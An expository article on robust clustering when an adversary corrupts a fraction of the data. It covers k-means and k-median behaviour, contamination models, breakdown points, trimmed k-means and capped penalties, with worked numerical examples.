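# Robust clustering when part of the data is adversarially corrupted

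## What are k-means and k-median, and what does it mean to corrupt their data?

Clustering divides unlabelled data into groups whose members lie close together. Biologists use it to group species, and engineers use it to organise wireless sensor networks (Jana, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023, *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees*). The best-known methods represent each group by a single point, its centre, and assign every sample to the nearest centre. The number of centres, k, is fixed beforehand.

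Robust clustering is the study of such methods when some of the samples do not come from the source the analyst intended. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that the causes range from curation mistakes to deliberate poisoning of the data. To cover all these cases, theorists assume that an adversary controls a fraction ε of the n samples, or z = εn samples, and places them wherever they do the most harm. Samples the adversary has not touched are called inliers, and the rest are called outliers, even if they lie in the middle of the inliers.

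### Three objectives and one algorithm

For example, we might cluster the six numbers 0, 1, 5, 20, 21 and 25 around k = 2 centres. Let d(x, C) be the distance from a sample x to the nearest centre in the set C. The three standard objectives each have a different best pair of centres for these numbers.

| Objective | Cost of the centres C | Best two centres | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | sum of d(x, C)² | 2 and 22 | 28 |
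| k-median | sum of d(x, C) | 1 and 21 | 10 |
| k-centre | largest d(x, C) | 2.5 and 22.5 | 2.5 |

K-means, k-median and k-centre all split the numbers into the same two groups but place the groups' centres differently. The k-centre objective depends only on the sample farthest from its centre, so a single far outlier can outweigh all the other samples.

Theorists don't expect a fast exact algorithm for large inputs, so they settle for an approximation ratio ρ, a guarantee that the cost found is at most ρ times the lowest possible. For k-centre, a simple greedy method achieves ρ = 2, and no polynomial-time method can do better unless P = NP, according to *An Improved Greedy Approximation for (Metric) k-Means* (2026). For k-median in general metric spaces, no polynomial-time method can achieve a ratio below 1 + 2/e, about 1.74, unless P = NP. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part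 II* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reaches 1.95 with the help of a companion paper.

In practice most people run Lloyd's algorithm, a heuristic for k-means that alternates between labelling every sample with its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its samples. Suppose it starts on the six numbers with the badly chosen centres 0 and 1. The first centre gets only the sample 0 and the second gets the other five, so the centres become 0 and 14.4. The samples 1 and 5 are now closer to the first centre, so the next centres are 2 and 22. Relabelling then changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

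The algorithm always stops. Relabelling cannot raise the cost, and neither can averaging, because the average is the single centre that minimises a group's cost. Tao's *Clustering* uses this lemma for the same purpose. There are only finitely many ways to divide n samples into k groups, so the cost cannot keep falling forever.

Lloyd's algorithm can stop at a clustering far worse than the best one, even when no data is corrupted. Suppose four samples lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 tall, and the two centres start at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges. Each centre is already the average of its row, so the algorithm stops at once with a sum of squared distances of 16. Pairing the corners by column would give a sum of 1. Widening the rectangle makes the gap arbitrarily large.

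### The best single centre

The lemma about averages comes from one line of algebra. If m is the mean of n samples and c is any other candidate centre, then

Σ|x − c|² = Σ|x − m|² + n|c − m|²,

because the deviations from the mean sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. The second term on the right is positive unless c = m.

Minimising the sum of distances, rather than squared distances, gives a different centre. On a line, this centre is the ordinary median. Moving the centre slightly to the right increases its distance to every sample on the left and decreases its distance to every sample on the right by the same amount, so the sum is lowest when both sides have the same number of samples. In any dimension, the point that minimises the sum of distances is called the geometric median. *A penalized criterion for selecting the number of clusters for K-medians* (2022) states that this point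 is unique when the data do not lie along a straight line.

Distance affects the two centres very differently. The arrows from the mean to the samples add up to zero, so a sample a thousand times farther away counts a thousand times as much. For the geometric median, when it does not coincide with a sample, the arrows add up to zero after each is scaled to length one, so only a sample's direction from the median matters.

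If the adversary replaces the 5 in the group 0, 1, 5 with 2,999, the mean jumps from 2 to 1,000, but the median stays at 1.

Statisticians measure this with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted samples that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines it for a finite sample of size n by treating corruption as the replacement of samples. Under this definition, the breakdown point is 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for the median on a line, which for large n are practically zero and one half.

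No estimator of location can have a breakdown point above one half if shifting all the data by t also shifts its estimate by t. To see why, suppose the sample is split into equal halves A and B. The adversary can shift B by t and leave A alone, or shift A by −t and leave B alone. The second data set is the first moved by −t, so the two estimates are exactly |t| apart, and at least one of them is |t|/2 or more away from the estimate on the original data. Because t can be arbitrarily large, corrupting half the data can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The geometric median reaches this limit of one half. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) notes that when the geometric median is not unique, a tie-breaking rule that ignores the shift requirement can tolerate one more replaced point, which a 1991 proof had overlooked.

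Staying finite is a weak promise, though, and it helps to know how far the geometric median moves before it breaks. Call the geometric median g, the mean of the inliers m, the distance between them D, and the average distance of an inlier from m r. By the triangle inequality, each inlier x is at least D − |x − m| away from g, and each outlier is at most D closer to g than to m. Add these up over all n samples and use the fact that g has the smallest total distance of any point. The result is

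D ≤ 2r (n − z)/(n − 2z),

which is the bound that *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) proves in slightly different notation. With a tenth of the samples corrupted, the geometric median stays within 2.25 r of the inliers' mean. With 40 per cent it stays within 6 r, and with 49 per cent within 51 r. And all of this concerns one centre. With several, k-median loses the protection, since a distant outlier can capture a centre for itself.

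### What the adversary may do

Huber's contamination model is the oldest and mildest model of corruption, and *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) presents it alongside stronger ones. Every sample comes from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the real distribution and Q is any noise distribution the adversary picks. The adversary may know P and the algorithm but must choose Q before anyone draws a sample. The number of outliers among n samples is random and equals εn only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, about 38 per cent of data sets contain more than five outliers, so a method that discards exactly five points will often discard too few.

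An adversary who sees the data before adding points is stronger, because they can put outliers where this particular sample is thin or in the gap between two groups. Jana and colleagues work with this model.

Replacement, which Diakonikolas and Kane call strong contamination, is stronger still. The adversary inspects the n real samples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. Under both addition and replacement, the analyst ends up with n points, of which n − z are inliers. After addition the inliers are still a random sample from P, but after replacement they are the points the adversary chose to leave, and this selection can itself do damage. Diakonikolas and Kane give the extreme example of a distribution on the line that puts probability ε on its own mean and has no other repeated values. With clean data, the analyst can find the mean by waiting for a value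 to occur twice, but an adversary who removes the repeats removes all the sample's information about the mean.

Seeing the data before corrupting it gives an adversary little advantage if data are plentiful. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares adaptive adversaries, who see the data first, with oblivious ones, who must choose their corruptions without seeing it. If an algorithm withstands an oblivious adversary, running it on a random part of a polynomially larger sample works nearly as well against the adaptive adversary who makes the same type of corruption. The theorem doesn't show that different types, such as adding points and replacing them, are equivalent. The paper's bound on the larger sample size grows with the fourth power of the original size, and some growth is unavoidable. An analyst with a fixed dataset can therefore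 use this method only by ignoring most of the data.

Outliers also occur without an adversary, when the real distribution has heavy tails and occasionally produces a huge value. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, prove that any deterministic estimator that still works when an adversary replaces a constant fraction of the data also handles heavy tails. The converse is false, so a method tested only on heavy-tailed data may still fail when an adversary chooses the outliers.

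Corruption is also harder to detect in clustering because the data has no labels. In supervised learning, each sample is an input paired with a label, and in one common model of corruption the adversary can change labels but not inputs. A defender can then look for labels that contradict those of nearby inputs, or count how often a trained predictor disagrees with the labels. Even if the adversary corrupts both inputs and labels, the defender can still compare one with the other. A clustering analyst has only positions, and whether a position looks odd depends on the centres, which the outliers may already have moved. Suppose a dataset has 97 points near 0 and three at 50. The three could be a rare but real group, or they could have been planted by the adversary. The analyst cannot tell which from the data alone and has to add an assumption, for instance that every real group makes up at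 least a share α of the real data.

### Three ways to score the result

Guarantees for robust clustering come in three kinds, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one as another.

The trimmed cost is the clustering cost after leaving out the z samples farthest from the centres. If we add the outlier 1,000 to the six numbers and set z = 1, the trimmed k-means cost of the centres 2 and 22 is still 28. A guarantee on trimmed cost applies to the given dataset. It needs no assumption about where the data came from, so it doesn't show whether the groups are real.

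The mislabelling rate is the fraction of inliers placed in the wrong group, after matching the group names to the true groups as well as possible. It makes sense only if true groups exist, and when they overlap, no method can reduce it below a certain minimum. This minimum depends on the separation Δ, the smallest distance between two true centres, relative to the noise level σ, the spread of the data around a centre in any one direction. In a simulation by Jana and colleagues with two round clouds and Δ about 1.6 times σ, assigning each point to the nearest true centre put 21.8 per cent of the points in the wrong group, even with no outliers.

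*Robust k-means Clustering for Distributions with Two Moments* (Klochkov, Kroshnin and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) defines the distortion of a set of centres as the expected squared distance from a new sample to its nearest centre. The excess distortion is the distortion of the learned centres minus that of the best possible centres. For k = 1, it equals the squared distance between the learned centre and the true mean.

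The rectangle shows that a clustering with a lower cost can have less accurate labels. Suppose the true groups are its two rows, and the data also includes a far outlier that the method may discard. The lowest-cost clustering pairs the corners by column, which gives a trimmed cost of 1 but mislabels half the inliers. Pairing them by row, the poor solution where Lloyd's algorithm can stop, gives a trimmed cost of 16 but labels every inlier correctly.

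A clustering can group every inlier correctly and still fit new data poorly. Suppose new points are equally likely to be 0, 1, 5, 20, 21 or 25, and the adversary adds the point 34 to a sample containing each of these values once. Ordinary k-means with two clusters then puts its centres at 2 and 25. Every inlier is still in the correct group, but the expected cost on a new point rises from 4.67 to 9.17.

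Klochkov and colleagues give an example in which the centres have zero distortion on the sample but are still wrong. For n = 100, their distribution takes the value 0 with probability 0.99 and the value 10 with probability 0.01. Centres at 0 and 10 would have no distortion. But in about 37 per cent of samples the value 10 never appears, so all hundred points are 0 and the method's only useful centre is at 0. The excess distortion is then 0.01 × 10² = 1, and it would be 10,000 if the rare value were 1,000. An adversary who may replace three points can cause the same failure in 98 per cent of samples by changing every 10 to a 0, and the corrupted data contain nothing that looks like an outlier.

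## How can a few corrupted points ruin a clustering?

An outlier does the most harm when it takes a centre away from the real data. Suppose the real data are 50 points at 0 and 50 at 10, with k = 2, and the adversary adds a single point at M > 10. In the optimal clustering, either each real group keeps its own centre and the added point joins the group at 10, or the added point has its own centre and the two real groups share the other.

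In k-means, if one centre goes to the corrupted point at M, the real groups at 0 and 10 share a centre at 5. Each of the 100 real samples then contributes 25, so the total cost is 2,500 wherever M is. If the groups keep their own centres, the second centre moves slightly from 10 towards M, and the cost is (50/51)(M − 10)², which passes 2,500 when M is about 60.5. At M = 60 the damage is still slight, with the second centre at 10.98 and every real sample labelled correctly. At M = 61 the best centres are 5 and 61, half the real samples are in the wrong group, and the distortion on new data has risen from almost 1/2 to 25. The trimmed cost of these centres with z = 1 is 2,475, because the farthest point is now a real sample, although centres at 0 and 10 would make it zero.

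K-median tolerates a more distant outlier. If the two groups share a centre anywhere between 0 and 10, the total distance is 500. If they keep their own centres, the second one stays at 10, because the median of fifty 10s and one M is 10, and the total distance is M − 10. The real groups therefore merge only when M exceeds 510.

More planted points can do the same damage while lying closer to the real data. With ten planted points at M, k-means merges the real groups when (500/60)(M − 10)² exceeds 2,500, and k-median merges them when 10(M − 10) exceeds 500.

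| Points planted at M | k-means merges the real groups beyond | k-median merges them beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5 | 510 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 60 |
| 25 | 22.2 | 30 |
| 49 | 20.1 | 20.2 |

If two groups of m samples lie a distance D apart and z < m points are planted a distance L beyond one of them, the groups merge when L > D√((m + z)/(2z)) for k-means and when L > Dm/z for k-median. With a million samples in each group and one planted point, L has to exceed about 707 D for k-means and a million D for k-median. So k-median forces an attacker to plant the outliers farther away, much farther if they are rare, but does not prevent the attack.

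A single median resists outliers while they are in the minority, because moving the only centre towards them takes it away from all the real samples. With two centres, one can go to the outliers while the other stays with the real data, and the resulting value of the k-medians objective doesn't depend on how far away the outliers are. *An empirical comparison between stochastic and deterministic centroid initialisation for K-Means variations* (2019) overlooks this difference when it calls k-medians robust because the median has a breakdown point of 0.5. That figure describes how a centre moves when the cluster labels are fixed, but here the outliers change the labels.

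The same thing happens with overlapping groups. Ruwet and Haesbroeck (2011), in *Impact of contamination on training and test error rates in statistical clustering*, simulated samples of 500 points from two equal normal groups centred at −1 and 1 with σ = 1. On clean data, k-means and k-median both mislabelled about 16 per cent of new points. When 1 per cent of the sample lay at −40, the error rate of k-means rose to 50 per cent, while that of k-median stayed at 16 per cent. When 5 per cent lay there, both methods had an error rate of 50 per cent.

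Lloyd's algorithm does not always find the clustering with the smallest sum of squared distances, and here that can help. If it starts from centres at 0 and 10 with one planted point, it keeps the real groups apart until M passes 520, when the second centre passes 20 and the samples at 10 become closer to the first. But analysts commonly run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum. Any start that uses the planted point as a centre ends with the real groups merged once M exceeds 20, and for M between 60.5 and 520 merging them gives a smaller sum than keeping them apart. With 100 random starts, the chance that at least one uses the planted point as a centre is about 86 per cent.

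One remedy is to use more clusters. With k = 3, the planted point gets the third centre and the real groups keep theirs. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, note that some statisticians recommend this, but that outliers scattered in all directions would require a very large number of clusters. An adversary who knows k can also plant distant points in more places than there are spare centres.

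### Penalties that grow more slowly

K-means and k-median both sum a penalty Φ(t) over the samples, where t is the distance to the nearest centre. The penalty is t² for k-means and t for k-median. The derivative of Φ measures how hard a sample pulls on its centre. With a single centre, a penalty with a bounded derivative gives robust estimates because it limits how hard any sample can pull. Garcia-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, showed that a bounded derivative no longer gives this protection when k is at least 2, and called the finding surprising.

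A penalty can have a bounded derivative and still grow without limit. Huber's penalty, for instance, is t²/2 up to t = 1 and t − 1/2 after that. In the two-cluster example, the total Huber penalty is 450 if the real groups are merged and M − 10.51 if they are kept apart. The best clustering therefore gives a single planted point its own centre once M exceeds about 460.5, a slightly lower threshold than under k-median.

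Even log(1 + t) fails, although its derivative shrinks towards zero. Merging then gives a loss of 50 log 11, and one planted point has to lie about 10⁵² away before merging has the lower loss. No real measurement is that large, so a single point would not cause this failure in practice. But with ten planted points, M only has to exceed 161,060, and a corrupted data file could easily contain a value that large.

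The influence function, another standard measure of robustness, does not capture this failure. It measures the change in the estimate per unit of contamination when a vanishingly small share of contamination is placed at a fixed position. For k-median it is bounded, but García-Escudero and colleagues point out that the breakdown point is still zero. Both can be true because of the condition L > Dm/z. If L stays fixed while z/m shrinks to zero, the groups never merge, but an adversary can hold z fixed and increase L until they do. *Robustness of classification based on clustering* (Ruwet, 2011) extends the analysis to the labels. The distant point becomes a centre, one whole group of new samples gets the wrong label, and the breakdown point of the error rate is 1/n.

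A natural next step is to stop the penalty from growing at all. Georgogiannis (2016), in *Robust k-means*, analyses a method that allows each sample x an error term o. With c as its centre, the sample costs

½|x − c − o|² + f(|o|),

and the method chooses the o that makes this smallest. A non-zero o marks the sample as a suspected outlier, and f is the charge for marking it. If f is convex, one outlier can still break the method. The choice f(|o|) = λ|o| gives a Huber penalty, for example, with the results seen above. If the charge is instead a flat λ²/2 for any non-zero o, then up to a factor of two each sample costs its squared distance or λ², whichever is smaller. A sample farther than λ from every centre no longer pulls on any of them.

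Georgogiannis proves that with such non-convex penalties, a single replaced sample cannot drive a centre to infinity, provided the cap is low enough for the method to reject the sample. In the two-cluster example with λ = 100, rejecting the planted point adds 10,000 to the objective, while merging the real groups adds only 2,500, so one distant point is still enough to capture a centre. The adversary needs seven points when λ = 20 and 51 when λ = 6.

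However, Georgogiannis proves that for every penalty of this non-convex kind, there is a dataset on which replacing two samples breaks the method. For example, suppose the real samples are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20, with k = 2, and the adversary has put two points at the same distant M. With centres at 0 and M, the objective is at most 2λ², all of it from the samples at 10 and 20. If the planted pair has no centre, it alone contributes 2λ², and the real samples add more because they occupy three positions and have only two centres. One centre therefore goes to the planted pair whatever the value of λ.

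In this example, two centres did not fit the real data well to begin with. Georgogiannis blames the definition of the breakdown point, which considers the worst possible dataset. He notes that trimmed k-means, which discards the farthest points, has the same worst case. García-Escudero and colleagues similarly argue that if k − 1 centres fit the data almost as well as k, it is hard to call a clustering wrong for placing the last centre on an outlier.

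The capped penalty does much better on well-separated data. Suppose the inliers make up at least half the data and form equal groups inside balls of radius r, with the balls' centres more than about 6.8r apart. Georgogiannis shows that, for a suitable range of λ, the outliers then have no effect on how the inliers are grouped, wherever the adversary puts them. For the two-cluster example with ten planted points, that range runs from 5 to about 11, but the user has to find the range without knowing which samples are real. The theorem adapts a result from *Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise* (Ben-David and Haghtalab, 2014), which gives a way to make any centre-based algorithm robust to noise and proves that simpler fixes cannot match its guarantees.

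### When outliers cannot lie far away

Many kinds of data have a natural range. A pixel value lies between 0 and 255, and a survey answer may lie between 1 and 5, so an adversary cannot plant a point at 510. The last row of the table shows that if no sample can lie beyond 20, the adversary needs at least 50 points at M to capture a centre, as many as in a real group.

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Oligarchies*, turn this observation into a theorem about small planted sets, which they call oligarchies. They scale the data so that no two points, real or planted, are more than 1 apart. Suppose the N inliers form k groups, none wider than w, and every distance between groups is more than γ times every distance within a group. Let β be the share of inliers in the largest group. After the adversary adds z points, the optimal k-means clustering changes the status of at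 most a fraction

δ ≤ (8/γ²)(1 + 4z/(Nw²)) + 2kβ²

of all pairs of inliers, where a pair changes status if its two samples were together and are now apart, or the reverse. Similar bounds hold for k-median and for k-medoids, which requires each centre to be one of the samples.

The proof compares clusterings by the sum of squared distances from points to their centres. All z planted points can join one real group and contribute at most 4z to this sum, because no point lies more than 2 from an optimal centre. Two inliers from different groups that share a centre contribute at least half the squared distance between them. If the groups are large and far apart, merging them therefore adds more to the sum than absorbing the planted points.

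The stated bound is weak for small k. With k equal groups its last term is 2/k, so for k = 2 it allows every pair to change status. Even for large k it rules out little besides mass mergers, since two unrelated clusterings into k equal groups disagree on fewer than 2/k of the pairs. With 20 equal groups, each at most 1/40 wide and at least 1/2 from the others, and one planted point per thousand inliers, the bound on δ is about 0.25, but unrelated clusterings would disagree on less than a tenth of the pairs.

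The argument behind the bound also shows that, in the same example, no two groups can merge completely. If we pair off inliers that share a centre but come from different groups, using each inlier at most once, the pairs can contain at most 7.4 per cent of the inliers. Merging two groups completely would put 10 per cent in such pairs.

Other standard methods fail even with bounded data. Ackerman and colleagues prove that k − 1 planted points can be enough to overturn the following, however well separated the real groups are:

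- single, average and complete linkage, which start with every sample on its own and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters;
- k-centre, and the related objective that minimises the width of the widest cluster;
- Lloyd's algorithm when each starting centre is the sample farthest from those already chosen.

All of these methods find the clustering with the widest gaps whenever the gaps are wide enough. If the adversary puts k − 1 points far from one another and from the real data, the widest gaps separate the planted points from everything else. In the two-cluster example with k = 2, one planted point at 21 makes every method merge the two real groups, because it lies 11 from its nearest neighbours and the groups lie only 10 apart.

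Lloyd's algorithm with random starts resists corrupted points because a random draw rarely picks one. The guarantee of Ackerman and colleagues applies to the run with the lowest k-means objective out of many, and it requires at least one run to start with a centre in each real group. For ten equal groups and a 1 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives about 117,000 runs, and this figure grows exponentially with the number of groups.

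Users sometimes want a clustering to be sensitive to a few points. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of placing fire stations so that no household is too far from one. A few remote houses should change that plan, whereas a few faulty answers should not change the clustering in a psychological study that relies on self-reports.

All these results for bounded data need a limit on distance that the adversary cannot change. *Clustering Stable Instances of Euclidean k-means* (2017) objects to an earlier guarantee by Ackerman and Ben-David because a single outlier can make the diameter of a dataset arbitrarily large. The same problem arises here if the analyst computes the diameter from the corrupted data. Rescaling to a diameter of 1 then shrinks w, and the term 4z/(Nw²) grows until the bound is useless.

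### Points planted between the clusters

An adversary can also ruin a clustering with points inside the range of the real data. Suppose the real data form four groups of 50 samples, at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the analyst asks for k = 3. Two neighbouring groups have to merge, and each of the three possible mergers gives a sum of squared distances of 2,500. A single point planted at 5 adds nothing to this sum if the groups at 0 and 10 merge and about 24.5 otherwise, so those two groups merge. A point at 25 would merge the groups at 20 and 30 instead. García-Escudero and colleagues use a similar case to show that a clustering can change completely while every centre stays within the range of the data, so the breakdown point does not measure this kind of damage.

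Planted points can also move the boundary between two clear groups, which for k-means and k-median lies halfway between the centres. Suppose 49 samples lie at 0, one at 4.8 and 50 at 10. The k-means centres are 0.096 and 10, so the boundary is at 5.05 and the sample at 4.8 belongs to the left group. If an adversary plants ten points at 6, they join the right group and pull its centre to 9.33. This moves the boundary to 4.71, which puts the sample at 4.8 on the wrong side. The boundary settles at 4.63 after the centres adjust.

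The planted points lie close to the average of all 110 points, which is 5.13. A filter that removed the samples farthest from the average would therefore delete 99 of the 100 real samples before it reached a planted one. García-Escudero and colleagues call such outliers bridge points and note that standard robust tools for multivariate data cannot detect them, because they are not extreme in any coordinate. Distance from the nearest cluster centre is a better way to find them, since nearly all the real samples lie closer to a centre than the planted points do.

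This attack has a limited effect. When z planted points join a group of m, they pull its centre a fraction z/(m + z) of the way towards themselves, and the boundary moves half as far as the centre. Ten points planted halfway between two groups of 50 therefore move the boundary by only about 4 per cent of the gap. That may be enough for an adversary who wants to relabel particular samples near the boundary. The overall error rate changes less, at least for two equal and symmetric groups, because a small shift adds errors in one group and removes nearly as many from the other.

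With unequal groups, the errors no longer cancel. K-means already puts the boundary too close to the larger group, and Ruwet and Haesbroeck found that moderate outliers can make this much worse. Their groups were again centred at −1 and 1 with σ = 1, but contained 70 and 30 per cent of the real data. Putting 5 per cent of the sample at −4, only three standard deviations from the larger group's centre, raised the error on new points from 18.7 to 24.1 per cent. When the smaller group was at −1 instead, the same outliers moved the boundary back towards its proper place, and the error fell to 14.1 per cent, close to the lowest possible error of 13.9 per cent.

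## What share of corrupted points can any method survive?

Suppose the real data form ten groups of 100 samples, all of the same shape and far apart. An adversary adds another 100 samples somewhere else, arranged like a real group. The analyst now has eleven groups and knows that one is false, but the data would look the same whichever one it was. If each group is equally likely to be the false one, a method that returns ten groups drops it with probability 1/11. More data doesn't help, because an adversary who controls the same share of a larger sample can build a larger group.

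In general, an adversary who adds points needs to add as many as the smallest real cluster contains. If that cluster has a share α of the real data, the corrupted fraction of the final sample is α/(1 + α), or 9.1 per cent for ten equal clusters. With fewer points, the false cluster is smaller than every real one, so an analyst who knows α can reject it. The adversary doesn't have to see the data, since in Huber's model the noise distribution Q can be a copy of a real cluster in a new place.

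An adversary who replaces points needs only half as many. With ten groups of 100, the adversary can move 50 random points from one group to form a false group elsewhere, so the analyst sees nine groups of 100 and two of 50. One of the small groups is what remains of a real group, but the analyst cannot tell which from the data. Each replacement takes a point from the real group and adds one to the false group, so the two are the same size after αn/2 replacements, which is 5 per cent of the sample for ten equal groups.

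| Number of equal groups | Limit under addition, 1/(k + 1) | Limit under replacement, 1/(2k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

For a single group, both limits are one half, which is also the highest breakdown point of a location estimate that shifts when the data shift. When the groups are unequal, the smallest one sets the limit. If one of two groups has 1 per cent of the data, the replacement limit falls to 0.5 per cent, although a method may still find the larger group when more points are corrupted.

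These limits apply to methods that must return exactly k groups. A method that can return more than k groups can include both the real groups and the false one. Some algorithms come close to the limits when the groups are far enough apart.

### Why the breakdown point depends on the data

A particular method can fail at a much smaller share of corrupted points than these limits allow, and that share depends on the dataset. *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (Coretto and Hennig, 2017) gives two reasons. If two real groups lie close together, a few planted points can merge them, which frees a centre for distant outliers. If a real group is very small, a method has no more reason to place a centre there than in a planted group of the same size. Any breakdown guarantee better than the minimum therefore needs an assumption about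 how strongly the data are clustered.

Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A Robust Method for Cluster Analysis*, define three breakdown values. The individual value is the breakdown point for one dataset when some of its points are replaced. The universal value is the lowest individual value over all datasets. The restricted value is the lowest over a chosen class of datasets, such as those with well-separated groups.

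They apply these definitions to a method that discards z samples and divides the rest into k groups, choosing the discards and groups that minimise the determinant of the pooled scatter matrix. This determinant measures spread within the groups and allows for elongated shapes. For data on a line, it is the k-means objective, so the method is the same as trimmed k-means.

The universal value for the cluster means is only 2/n when k is at least 2, however many samples the method may discard. To see why, let k = 2 and z = 10, and suppose that 90 real samples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, while the other ten lie at 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000. The method discards the ten distant samples and puts both centres between −1 and 1.

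The adversary now replaces two of the central samples with a pair at M and M + 1, far beyond the rest. If the pair gets a centre and the method discards the ten scattered samples, the trimmed cost is at most 88.5. If the method discards the pair instead, it can discard only eight of the scattered samples, and keeping the other two raises the trimmed cost to at least 500,000. The pair therefore gets a centre however large M is.

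Outliers in the real data already account for every point the method can discard. Replacing two points would do the same damage in a sample of a million with equally awkward outliers, so the universal breakdown value tends to zero as n grows. As in Georgogiannis's example for capped penalties, the real data did not form two clear groups even before the corruption.

The method survives any single replaced sample only because of how it breaks ties. A lone outlier with its own centre adds nothing to the objective, and neither does a lone real sample, so the method can swap the outlier for a discarded real sample and get a tie. Gallegos and Ritter break such ties by choosing the solution whose centres are less spread out.

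### What trimming guarantees for separated groups

The restricted value is much better. Gallegos and Ritter consider datasets whose groups satisfy

(m − m′)ᵀ W⁻¹ (m − m′) > 2 · (max det W) / (min det W_C).

Here m and m′ are the means of any parts of two different groups, W is the pooled scatter matrix of any sufficiently large part of the data, and W_C is the scatter matrix of a subset of a certain size within one group. Moving the groups apart increases the left side and leaves the right side unchanged, so any k compact groups satisfy the condition once they are far enough apart. If every group also has more than 2z samples, and n is large enough for the dimension, the breakdown value for the means is exactly (z + 1)/n, so the method survives z replaced points, the same number it may discard.

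A short argument gives the same value for trimmed k-means in any dimension. Let W₀ be the k-means objective on the real data with each group's mean as a centre, and let D be the smallest distance between two samples from different groups. Suppose that D² > 2W₀, every group has more than 2z samples, and the adversary replaces at most z samples.

1. With the true group means as centres and the planted points discarded, the cost is at most W₀. The best trimmed cost is therefore at most W₀ too.
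2. If two real samples from different groups share a centre, they contribute at least D²/2 to the cost, which is more than W₀. The method therefore never keeps two such samples at one centre.
3. The adversary removes at most z samples from any group, and the method discards at most z more. It therefore keeps at least one sample from every group.
4. The k groups occupy k different centres, so the planted points cannot have a centre to themselves. Every centre lies within √W₀ of a real sample.

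The argument also shows that every inlier the method keeps is in the right group. With z + 1 replacements, the method must keep at least one planted point. If the adversary puts the planted points far from the real data and from one another, the one that remains pulls a centre away from the real data.

With ten groups of 100 points, the method can use z = 49. It then survives 49 replaced points but can fail at 50. At that level, 5 per cent of the data, no method can tell the real group from the false one.

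Discarding more points can make the method less safe. If z is more than half the size u of the smallest group, both Gallegos and Ritter's theorem and the argument above guarantee survival only up to u − z − 1 replacements. In the same example, the method is guaranteed to survive 39 replacements when z = 60, fewer than when z = 49. With 40 replacements, the adversary can shrink a group to 60 samples, and the method may then discard the whole group.

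These proofs require much more separation than real failures suggest is necessary. Gallegos and Ritter give an example with k = 2, z = 2 and ten numbers in two groups. The first group is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the second is a + 2, a + 3, a + 4, a + 5, a + 6. The adversary replaces a + 3 and a + 4 with a tight pair far away. The method can discard the pair, which gives a sum of squared distances of 56/3, about 18.7. It can instead give the pair its own centre, discard a + 5 and a + 6, and put a + 2 in the left group, which gives a sum of 10 + (5/6)(a + 2)². The second option gives the smaller sum only when a is below about 1.225.

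At a = 1 the ten numbers are evenly spaced and form no groups, so a gap slightly wider than the normal spacing is enough to protect the centres. Gallegos and Ritter's condition requires a > 20, and the condition D² > 2W₀ requires a > 6.3.

Because W₀ is a sum over all samples, D² > 2W₀ becomes harder to satisfy as n grows. For ten groups of 100 on a line with noise level σ, it requires a gap of about 45σ between the nearest samples of different groups. A smaller gap is enough if z is well below half the smallest group. With z = 25, the method keeps at least 50 samples of every group. If the real groups had to share nine centres, two groups would each have at least six samples at the same centre. Pairing these samples across the two groups shows that the cost would be at least 3D², so a gap of 19σ rules this out. That gap is also enough for larger samples if the shares of corrupted and discarded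 points stay the same.

The breakdown value also depends on which estimate we consider. For the pooled scatter matrix, Gallegos and Ritter prove a universal value of (z + k)/n when the method keeps enough samples. With ten groups, n = 1,000 and z = 49, the estimated spread stays bounded after any 58 replacements, in every dataset. Yet in some of these datasets, two replacements can move a centre arbitrarily far. The spread stays bounded because an isolated outlier with its own centre adds nothing to it.

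TCLUST extends trimmed k-means to groups of different sizes and shapes. Like trimmed k-means, it discards a fixed share of the points. It also limits the ratio between the largest and smallest variances, taken over all groups and directions. Ruwet, García-Escudero and colleagues proved in *On the breakdown behavior of the TCLUST clustering procedure* (2013) that it survives a share of corrupted points up to the share it discards, if the data are clustered well enough.

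A method can tolerate far more noise than the worst-case limit when nobody has aimed the noise at the clusters. In a simulation by Coretto and Hennig with 500 points in 20 dimensions, on average a third of the points were widely scattered noise and the rest came from five groups. The smallest group made up a tenth of the real data, so an adversary could have defeated any method by adding points that made up 9.1 per cent of the total. When TCLUST discarded the correct share of points and treated all groups as round and equally wide, it misclassified only 4.3 per cent of the points, counting noise as its own class. When it discarded the same share but allowed the variances to differ by a factor of 100, it misclassified 50 per cent, so trimming the right amount does not guarantee accurate labels.

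### Judging clusters instead of centres

Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown Points for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Location-Scale Mixtures*, proposes a breakdown point that depends on which samples end up together. He measures the similarity of two sets of samples C and D by

2|C ∩ D| / (|C| + |D|),

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. To test a cluster, the analyst adds points, runs the method again and looks only at how it now groups the original samples. The cluster has broken down if its similarity to the best-matching new cluster is 2/3 or less. The classification breakdown point is the smallest fraction of added points that can cause this.

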